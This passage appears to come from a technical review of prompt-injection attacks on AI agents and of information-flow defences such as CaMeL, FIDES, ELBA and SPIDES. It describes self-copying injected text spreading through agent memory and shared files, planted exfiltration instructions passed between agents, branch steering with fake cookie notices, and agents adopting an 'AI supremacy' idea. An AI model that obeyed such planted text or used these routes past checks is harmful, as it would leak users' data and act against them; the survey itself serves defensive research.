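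The injected text spread furthest when the models didn't have to reproduce it themselves. Out of a maximum of five hand-overs, chains averaged 4.8 when agents passed on an add-on package containing the text, and 3.0 when each model had to write the text out again, because the wording grew vaguer with each copy. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary controls switched on. Their projection that such a worm would infect most of the 40,000 installations is much weaker evidence, because it assumes that every agent interacts with five others in each round. Real computer viruses spread more slowly than such models predict.

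In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt, such as a devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI. One member of a six-agent coding team started out infected and could only send messages. The idea spread much less when that member could write to just one other agent and reach the rest only through it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the AI-supremacy idea, while Gemini 3 Flash adopted it.

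In longer chains of up to ten hand-overs, some ideas kept spreading but changed along the way. For example, a message about dependence on American technology became one about dependence on Linux. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". But they did not evolve ideas specifically to overcome the warning, which a determined attacker would try to do.

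*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies how injected text spreads between assistants through ordinary files that their users exchange. Each assistant has its own user and a private memory, and the assistants never communicate with each other. An assistant reads a poisoned report, stores the attacker's instructions in its memory and later puts them into an unrelated document, which another user's assistant reads. The experiment used 36 simulated groups of three to 12 people, with one poisoned file in each group.

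| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs with at least two hand-overs | Runs with at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

In the attack that produced these figures, infected assistants sent each new document to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the text. A network that allows connections only to approved addresses would block this, and the models would have to copy the text themselves, less accurately. Developing an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 jobs, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost.

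In larger groups of 30 agents, a few did most of the spreading, much as a few users did most of the sharing in Fred Cohen's 1984 measurements. More than half of the infected agents infected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an agent's memory therefore doesn't end an outbreak, because a file can reinfect it, as backup disks once reinfected organisations with old viruses.

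Defenders have an advantage against self-copying text that they lack against a single theft, because even an imperfect detector could end an outbreak, as with computer viruses. In the groups of 30, each agent infected early on passed the text to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. A filter that blocked 53 per cent of transmissions would bring even the higher figure below 1, so the outbreak could die out. But the copies are so similar that a filter that misses one may miss them all.

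### Spread outside experiments

None of these studies reports an uncontrolled outbreak among real users' agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says that Morris II showed such a worm was feasible but was not seen on public email systems. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes other demonstrations in which text spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), text spread between different makes of agent through stored files.

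The closest thing to a natural case arose while OpenAI was training its models against attacks. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that OpenAI found injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, but saw no effect beyond simulated tools. The paper also reports that 506 posts containing prompt injections appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. These posts show that people plant injections where agents will read them, but not that the injections spread from one agent to another.

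### What one CaMeL agent may accept from another

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill and colleagues) gives an example using CaMeL, which keeps the planning model from reading untrusted data. The paper studies hierarchies in which a parent agent calls other agents as tools, and each child treats its parent as its user.

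A user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, a second coordinates, and a third sends notifications. The database contains a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treat it as data. But the coordinator inserts the summary into the sentence "Send this summary to Julie", and the third agent receives the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planner reads the planted instruction in the summary and adds an email to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another.

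They also prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that some request will lead an agent to build an instruction for another agent from a tool's result. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so the theorem is best read as a claim that such requests exist, not that they are common.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call to a child agent two parts:

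```
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables = {"summary": summary}
)
```

The child's planner reads the message but is given only the variable's name, and its program fetches the contents when it runs. The interpreter blocks any call whose message depends on tool output, and it keeps the tags on variables as they pass between agents. Whatever the child returns counts as tool output, so the parent's planner doesn't read it either.

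If the interpreter enforces this rule, only the user's request and other trusted information determine which actions the whole system might take. As with a single CaMeL agent, untrusted data can still affect which branch is chosen and make Julie's summary false. Because data keeps its tags, a policy on who may read the applicants' details can also apply across all the agents, although the tests used no such policies. The current interpreter inherits CaMeL's failure to track some implicit flows, so the guarantee is weaker for the code than for the design.

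Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The improvement from 0.2 per cent to zero is small because AgentDojo's attacks were not written to exploit boundary laundering, and nobody adapted them to multi-CaMeL. On a second benchmark, separate CaMeL agents completed a smaller share of tasks than agents without CaMeL, and the new rule lowered that share by a further 3.2 percentage points.

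Less strict arrangements have also helped. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a six-agent system against 14 kinds of attack, and four changes to the system's architecture cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent.

Multi-CaMeL does not stop self-copying text from spreading between agents. Suppose a protected assistant drafts a reply from retrieved emails, as in Morris II. Its quarantined model may copy the planted text into the draft, and the assistant then sends the draft as planned. The text cannot add an action to the assistant's plan, but the recipient's assistant may be unprotected. The protected assistant can therefore pass on the infection without being harmed itself. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this with Kimi-K2.5, which passed the text on in 55 per cent of trials but ran the harmful command in 48 per cent.

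The guarantee also covers only trees, in which each agent has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory, message queues and conversations between agents of equal rank to future work. Most of the experiments on self-copying text used such arrangements.

### Limits on distance and on provenance

Fred Cohen wrote that nobody had found a practical use for limited transitivity, but his flow-distance rule would give the five agents above some protection. If a customer's email has distance 0 when it arrives at Mail, anything derived from it has distance 1 at Notes, 2 at Code and 3 at Release. A threshold of 1 would protect Code and Release without anyone having to work out which link to restrict. It would also stop every genuine bug report from reaching Code, including the category that the restricted link lets through.

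How far injected text travels from agent to agent is a poor measure of danger when many agents read the same source. The long-lived document in *Share-Borne AI Virus* led to 22 infections, 14 of them in agents that had read the document itself. A rule that stopped the text after its first readers would have prevented only the other eight. In a group chat, an infected agent can reach every member in one step.

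Provenance is more useful. Multi-CaMeL's rule for messages works like a test on one of Cohen's flow lists, because it rejects anything with a tool's output in its history, however many agents have handled it since. Information that failed the test was unusable under Cohen's rule, but Multi-CaMeL still lets the child agent use it as data, so the system loses less functionality. The rule is a practical use of limited transitivity, though it works only when combined with a limit on function.

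Software has to enforce restrictions based on the record of origin, because telling the model about it is not enough. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of every message between agents, which on its own reduced successful attacks by only 5 per cent. Labelling worked much better when combined with other defences, but the attacks in that test were written by hand. A signature that software checks gives stronger protection. *EVOMAL* (2026) considers coding agents that save reusable skills to a common library, and proves that infections die out if new skills stay in quarantine until they have a valid signature. This is another form of endorsement, and it depends on nobody signing an infected skill.

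Files that pass between strangers' assistants will usually arrive with no record the recipient can trust. The recipient's software can still mark the whole file as untrusted and keep that mark on anything the assistant stores from it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the assistants' memory kept no such marks, so instructions from a stranger's report later looked like the assistant's own notes. The paper tested a classifier that predicts from the wording whether a note came from someone other than the user. It caught every infected note from the main attack but also flagged four of 24 harmless ones. Marking the file when it arrived would make this prediction unnecessary.

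## What usefulness the restricted designs give up

Marking a stranger's report as untrusted keeps an assistant from treating it as the user's own notes, but it also hinders the assistant when the user wants it to act on the report's recommendations. A restriction therefore reduces an agent's usefulness mainly when the agent must read untrusted text to choose its actions.

### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

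Costa and colleagues define this distinction formally. For a given task, let A(d) be the set of action sequences (tool calls and the final answer) that complete it when the agent's data sources contain d. The task is data-independent if the same sequence belongs to A(d) for every possible d, and data-dependent otherwise.

A request to send the top three emails in a mailbox to a colleague is data-independent. The agent reads the emails into a variable and sends the variable's contents, and those two calls work whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues give the example of a data-dependent request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent has to make a payment if the only task is a gas bill, but send a message if the only task is to write to the plumber, so no single sequence of calls works for both.

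Some data-dependent tasks require giving the planner very little information. For example, a planner that adds meetings requested by email needs only a yes or no on whether an email contains a request. A quarantined model can then extract the date and the names without passing them to the planner.

A task can also be easier than it looks if some of the data is trusted. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change the user's bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues treated the amounts and dates as trusted and the descriptions as untrusted. FIDES flagged a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading any description. That completed the task, but the same method would miss a small payment with an alarming description.

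### What each kind of plan can do

The table compares three designs. The first is a fixed plan that only passes results from one tool to the next. The second is a fixed plan that can also query a quarantined model and branch on the answers. The third is an agent, such as FIDES, that may read untrusted text but can no longer act on its own after doing so.

| Request | Fixed plan | Fixed plan with quarantined answers | Agent that may read, then loses powers |
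|---|---|---|---|
| Send my top three emails to Sam | yes | yes | yes |
| Send Sam a summary of them | no | yes | yes, through a quarantined model |
| Add a meeting if an email asks for one | no | yes, if a yes-or-no answer may affect the calendar | yes, on the same condition or with approval |
| Complete the tasks due today | no | only the kinds of task that the plan foresaw | reads the list, then needs approval for each consequential action |

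The last row is the hard case because the user wants untrusted text to act as instructions. If several people share the to-do list and one item is to send the customer list to a new supplier, that item may be genuine or planted, like the refund approvals that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian discuss. Every design that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions has to refuse the item in both cases or ask the user.

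A planner could try to foresee every task by writing a branch for each tool and taking the arguments from the list. The plan would then be an interpreter running the list as its program, as happened in two of the attacks that got past CaMeL with its policies off. A useful compromise is a plan with a few specific branches. Branches for paying a known company and messaging a known contact would handle the gas bill and the plumber, and would leave the customer list for the user to deal with.

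*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent may have good reason to follow external documentation, for instance to install a program, and that cautious flow rules can stop it from doing so. Coding agents often face this situation.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues classify 26 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks as needing only a fixed plan, 51 as also needing a quarantined model, and 20 as data-dependent. Most of the data-dependent tasks involve banking or Slack. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that FIDES and an ordinary agent, both using GPT-4o, completed in 2025 when there were no attacks. "Checks" means that the software labels data and refuses calls that break a policy.

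| Tasks | Data-dependent | Ordinary agent, no checks | FIDES, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0 | 75.0 | 63.5 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 10.0 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 43.8 | 98.8 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 42.9 | 93.3 | 63.8 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Mean of the four | | 84.3 | 60.6 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The figures include two separate losses in usefulness. Hiding data in variables makes the agent's work more complicated, even when no policy refuses a call. Costa and colleagues put this loss at 6.3 per cent in their summary without naming a model. That figure does not match the GPT-4o results, which show a gap of 23.7 points, and may refer to o1, the stronger reasoning model they also tested. Turning the checks on lowered FIDES's score by about another 10 points.

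The other headline figure for FIDES is a gain of 8 per cent, or 16 per cent with o1, over an ordinary agent under the same checks. With GPT-4o, its task completion rate was 34 points lower than that of an ordinary agent with no checks.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Some of the losses were intended, since many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Others came from GPT-4o's mistakes. It confused variable names, and in one Slack task it fetched a list of channels it did not need, which made its conversation untrusted and blocked the rest of the work.

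Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to the comparison itself. The agents with checks had to finish without any human help, while the ordinary agent could send messages and move money without asking anyone. Products usually do ask. Kolluri and colleagues therefore made the ordinary agent request approval for every consequential action, and made the others request it only for calls that broke a policy. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that knows the policies and plans around them. With the model o3-mini, the results on AgentDojo were:

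| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks every time | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary, with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, labels make an agent more useful because they show which actions it can safely take without asking. This argument is persuasive for a company that would otherwise require approval for every action, but less so for a user who has already turned off approval prompts.

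A later system lets the agent keep planning after it has read something. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, in which the model acts by writing short Haskell programs. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it uses a forbidden operation. The program can start a subagent, which reads untrusted data, loses privileges accordingly and returns a labelled result that the parent can pass on without reading. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the subagent keeps its tools, and the labels determine which ones it can still use. The policy is a form of Biba's low-water mark.

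Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The table gives the number of tasks completed without attacks.

| Model | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

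With policies off, the two systems are nearly level, so planning everything in advance only slightly reduces usefulness on these tasks. The policies reduce it far more, lowering ELBA's total across the four models from 64 to 37 and CaMeL's from 61 to 20. The sample is small, and for Opus 4.8 the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the systems runs from 7 points in CaMeL's favour to 34 in ELBA's. ELBA's lead is clearer in the larger set of runs with attacks.

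Both systems resisted every attack on this benchmark without the policies, so adding the policies prevented no further attacks. To test the policies against a stronger attacker, Zhou and colleagues forced ELBA's subagents to follow any instructions in the planted text. Up to 42 per cent of attacks then succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them.

### Tasks that change along the way

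AgentDojo has few tasks in which the agent must revise its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six, using a narrower definition of replanning than Costa and colleagues use. Its benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, all of which require replanning. Each task contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the customer must log in first. A defence that ignores every instruction it finds therefore cannot score well.

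The results below are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, a separate model trained to resist injections. DRIFT starts with a plan and lets a second component relax it as the task develops. PIGuard and PromptGuard 2 are detectors.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
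| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL also scored zero with the three other models in the main comparison. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute the zeros to its fixed program, and the benchmark is built from the tasks that such a program handles worst. The zeros may have other causes too. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL also needs a full description of what every tool returns, because the planner has to write code to handle the results before seeing any of them.

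The detectors also did badly on these tasks. PIGuard flagged the helpful instructions along with the harmful ones. PromptGuard 2 reduced usefulness only slightly when there was no attack, but when there was one, it discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed. Any defence that treats all outside instructions alike will therefore lose usefulness on these tasks, whether it detects attacks or restricts the agent.

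Newer designs recover part of the loss. *ROPE* (2026), which enforces rules about where data came from, completed 22 to 45 per cent of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 5 to 15 per cent for an older defence of the same type. Every defence still had difficulty with requests that leave the choice of action open. Undefended agents have difficulty with them too, and none of the four models could complete three of the eight such requests.

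*Trident* introduces another benchmark of data-dependent tasks. In 43 of its 45 tasks, the request leaves at least part of the plan to untrusted content, and the injection is in that same content. Designers chose these proportions to expose weaknesses, so neither benchmark shows how often people make such requests.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares restriction and detection more directly. On newly generated test cases, 17.5 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5 per cent and completed 27.5 per cent of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, let 7.5 per cent of attacks through and completed 90 per cent of tasks. The percentages are all consistent with a set of 40 cases, which would mean that CaMeL let through only two fewer attacks than PromptArmor. The attacks were not adapted to either defence. The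 difference in completed tasks, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

### Agents that use a screen

An agent that operates a computer normally takes a screenshot before each click to decide where to click, which seems incompatible with planning in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two are compatible using OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP.

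In their design, the planner never sees the screen. It writes one complete program with a branch for each situation it expects, roughly like this:

```
view = describe_screen()
if verify("a cookie notice is visible", view):
    click(find("button that accepts cookies"))
```

A quarantined vision model describes the screen and finds the coordinates of buttons. A second quarantined call compares the description with the planner's guess and returns true or false. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, while CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. The planner needed detailed instructions to write such plans. The agent solved 35 of 60 tasks within three tries with those instructions and 11 with a generic prompt.

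| Model that reads the screen | Tasks | Solved in one try | Within three tries | Within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |

Foerster and colleagues summarise the first row by saying that the design retains up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five plans worked, and it falls to 28 per cent for a single try. In ordinary use, somebody would have to work out which attempt had succeeded, and a failed attempt might already have altered files or sent a message. The counts imply that each row covers only tasks that the same model had already solved in at most 15 steps without the restriction, so the table leaves out any task that only the restricted agent could solve. This omission could understate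 the design's usefulness.

They also report that small open models improved by up to 19 per cent. That figure is the relative gain for UI-TARS, which scored 24.4 per cent on all 369 tasks without the restrictions and 29.0 per cent with them, but the restricted agent had three tries and the unrestricted one apparently had one. Of the 339 tasks that software can mark automatically, the restricted agent solved 51 on its first try, and the counts imply that the unrestricted agent solved 60.

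Even the lower figures are surprisingly good for an agent that plans without seeing the screen. They suggest that many computer tasks depend less on what appears on the screen than designers usually assume. The choice of screen-reading model made little difference (scores with the three models were within 3.3 points of each other on the same 60 tasks), so better planners should help. OSWorld's instructions may make the method look better than it is, though, because Foerster and colleagues consider many of its tasks data-independent by nature.

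The plan can still contain a harmful branch. In an attack called branch steering, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan has a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The attacker supplies only a false observation and adds no action to the plan.

Foerster and colleagues tried two safeguards. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped the fake notice in one type of advertisement but not in another. Asking a second model to confirm each click did not reliably separate fake notices from real ones, and small changes to an advertisement's pixels got past both checks. Policies like CaMeL's are hard to apply to clicks because clicking on a pair of coordinates might log in, delete a file or open a website. An attacker would find it harder to steer a plan into something like a bank transfer,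 which would require several false observations in the right order.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives clicks a meaning, at least in a browser. The user lists the websites whose owners they trust, and those owners label each part of a page. A shop might mark its prices as trusted, its customers' reviews as untrusted and the saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES hides restricted parts in variables, as FIDES does. It treats any click on a trusted site as consequential, because the user may have an account there, and requires approval if untrusted text could have influenced the click.

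The test used 56 tasks on 28 interlinked mock websites, with models from 2026. The first two columns are calculated from the paper's results for each type of task.

| Model | All tasks, no defence | All tasks, SPIDES | Data-dependent tasks, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 94.7% |
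| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 92.0% |

The losses are much smaller than those of FIDES in 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the defence than without it. Its provider's safety filters blocked some tasks whose attachments contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES kept some of those attachments from reaching the model.

The high scores on data-dependent tasks depend on user approval. The agent may ask to read a hidden value, after which it needs approval to act, and the user approved every request in these runs. SPIDES averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task, and it still leaves the hard case for the user to decide.

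### Costs that completion scores leave out

Asking for approval protects users only if they pay attention to the requests. SPIDES blocked every attack in tests that gave the attacker control over the output of any model that read the attacker's instructions, but those tests assumed that the user always recognises a harmful request. At 1.84 approvals per task, someone who delegates 20 tasks a day would see about 37 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people in this position stop reading the requests, and leave the design of clearer ones to future work.

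Better planning can reduce how often the agent interrupts the user. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten actions. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email first, then carry out all ten on its own. This saves nine interruptions but makes security depend on one decision. If an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user overlooks it, Prudentia can carry out that item too without asking again.

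Labelling adds work beyond writing policies. SPIDES needs the owners of trusted websites to label their pages and keep the labels correct as the pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the descriptions that sites already provide for screen readers. The comparison relies on an optimistic view of how diligent owners are, and a wrong label either exposes private data or blocks legitimate work.

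The designs vary widely in the tokens, money and time they use. On OSWorld, the version based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unrestricted agent. A version based on FIDES solved about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step. SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 with no defence. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL.

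Restricted agents also take engineering work to make useful. Foerster and colleagues write that making theirs useful took as much effort as building an ordinary computer-use agent. Most of that work can be reused, because problems such as cookie notices and failed clicks are much the same from one task to the next.

Restriction occasionally saves money. Zhou and colleagues used ELBA to compile bibliographies under a rule that every entry must come unaltered from a trusted database. None of ELBA's 925 citations was invented, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The ordinary agent also used 65 times as many input tokens, because it had to read the search results that ELBA handled in code.

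### Do labels accumulate until agents can do little?

The drift towards isolation that Cohen predicted can happen to an agent within a single task. In the FIDES experiments, adding checks to the ordinary agent cut the share of Slack tasks it completed from 93.3 per cent to 20 per cent, because one untrusted message restricted everything the agent did afterwards.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies the same effect in simulated teams of agents, without using a language model. Each task consists of up to 20 tool calls, some of which introduce sensitive data. An agent that receives sensitive data keeps the sensitive label permanently, even if it only relays the data. The paper measures lost usefulness as the share of calls made under a sensitive label.

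The share of labelled calls also depended on how the agents were connected. If a mail agent with a label reports to a coordinator, which passes the report to a calendar agent, the coordinator gets the label too and spreads it to every agent it later writes to. With five agents and four sensitive calls, a central coordinator raised the share of labelled calls by about 5 percentage points over direct links. A ring, in which each agent communicates only with its two neighbours, raised it by about 3 points.

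Adding agents reduced the spread because each agent had its own memory. Giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents also reduced it. But more agents means more links to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Labels kept building up even with the best possible layout, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove them.

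Their simulation closely matches Cohen's assumptions, since nothing in it can lower a label. It also counts every labelled call as a loss, although a real policy would allow many of them. It is good evidence that splitting work among agents slows the drift without stopping it, but weak evidence of how much work a real team would lose.

Real designs have other ways to limit the drift:

- **Hiding data in variables** keeps labels out of the conversation. With checks on, this raised completed Slack tasks from 20 to 47.6 per cent in the FIDES experiments. It works until the planner has to look. In the SPIDES tests, agents asked to see a hidden value between one and three times per task on average.
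- **Fixed answer formats** let a yes-or-no answer through under a milder rule, but only when the designer can list the useful answers in advance.
- **Subagents** take on the label in place of their parent. ELBA's subagents read the untrusted text, and the parent keeps its powers as long as it does not read the result.
- **Endorsement** removes the label altogether, at the price of a person's time and occasional mistakes.
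- **More precise labels** avoid some of the unnecessary ones. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually influenced each tool call. With a small open model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unneeded labels, at a miss rate of 3.9 per cent of runs.

Sightline's estimates sometimes miss a flow, which a cautious label never does, so the system again relies on a judgement that an attacker can try to fool. No attack in Sightline's tests got past the integrity policy because of a missed flow, but a determined attacker would target those misses.

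Cohen was therefore right about agents that only add labels, and they reach his end state within minutes. Agents with the five remedies settle at an intermediate level that depends on how often their work requires reading untrusted text before acting.

### What companies deploy

The main products let a general-purpose model read untrusted content and choose its own actions, with confirmations, sandboxes and filters as safeguards. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, write that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot rely on a human to confirm consequential actions, such as running code or deleting files. Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code makes read-only tool calls without asking and requests confirmation for the rest. Kolluri and colleagues add that these products use imperfect rules of thumb to decide when to ask, because the products do not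 track where data came from.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combines an operating-system sandbox with rules that match the text of each command, and asks the user about commands that the rules do not settle. Zhou and colleagues criticise the rules and the prompts to the user. The commands shown to users are often too long to judge, and a fault that a user reported in March 2026 let a forbidden command through if it came second in a chain, because the software checked only the first command. A rule about which files an agent may change would be easier to understand and harder to evade than a rule about the wording of commands.

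Chrome's second model, which can veto actions, and the logged-out mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser are also partial restrictions. Microsoft has gone furthest towards using labels by deploying a form of FIDES. This version trusts unlabelled data by default, so developers do not have to label everything before the agent becomes useful, but the guarantee is lost wherever they have not labelled the data.

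All of these products contain restrictions that Cohen would have recognised. A sandbox is a partition, a login-free mode limits sharing, and a confirmation is an endorsement. The products mostly lack a rule that untrusted text may never determine a consequential action, which is the restriction that would reduce their usefulness the most.

### The case for accepting some risk

People buy a general-purpose agent largely for work they cannot specify in advance. An agent that can handle only requests its designers foresaw competes with ordinary software, which is cheaper and more reliable. On this view, a vendor should accept that some attacks will succeed, as antivirus makers did, and focus on making them rare and limiting the damage.

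A rough calculation shows when this is reasonable. Let V be the value of an average task and L the share of tasks that a restriction would prevent. Let p be the chance that a task meets an injection, q the chance that the injection succeeds without the restriction, and H the average harm if it does. If the restriction would stop every such attack, leaving it out is worthwhile when

V × L > p × q × H.

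Suppose a task is worth $5, the restriction prevents the agent from completing 10 per cent of tasks, one task in 1,000 exposes the agent to an injection, and 5 per cent of injections succeed. The restriction then costs 50 cents per task, and leaving it out is worthwhile as long as the average successful attack does less than $10,000 of harm. If half of the injections succeed, that threshold falls to $1,000. Leaving out the restriction is clearly worthwhile for a shopping assistant with a small spending limit, but probably not for an agent with access to a company's payroll.

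The least reliable number in the calculation is q. Both systems in the ELBA comparison resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks without any policies, which suggests that q is very low for current models, but those attacks are old and widely known. Zhou and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in which OpenAI's own automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. The value of p can also change quickly, because successful attacks encourage more attacks.

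An attack text that works on one user's agent will often work on every agent that runs the same model, so many users can lose money at once. The average doesn't reflect this risk to the vendor. An individual might sensibly accept a small chance of losing $1,000, but a company with ten million users would have to plan for many of them losing it at the same time.

An agent could follow a fixed plan whenever the request allows one, and otherwise read untrusted text and ask the user for approval. Prudentia and SPIDES already behave roughly like this. Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a set of simple browser tasks that never required reading a stranger's text before acting. The remaining risk and interruptions would then come from requests like the to-do list, where the user has asked the agent to take instructions from somebody else.
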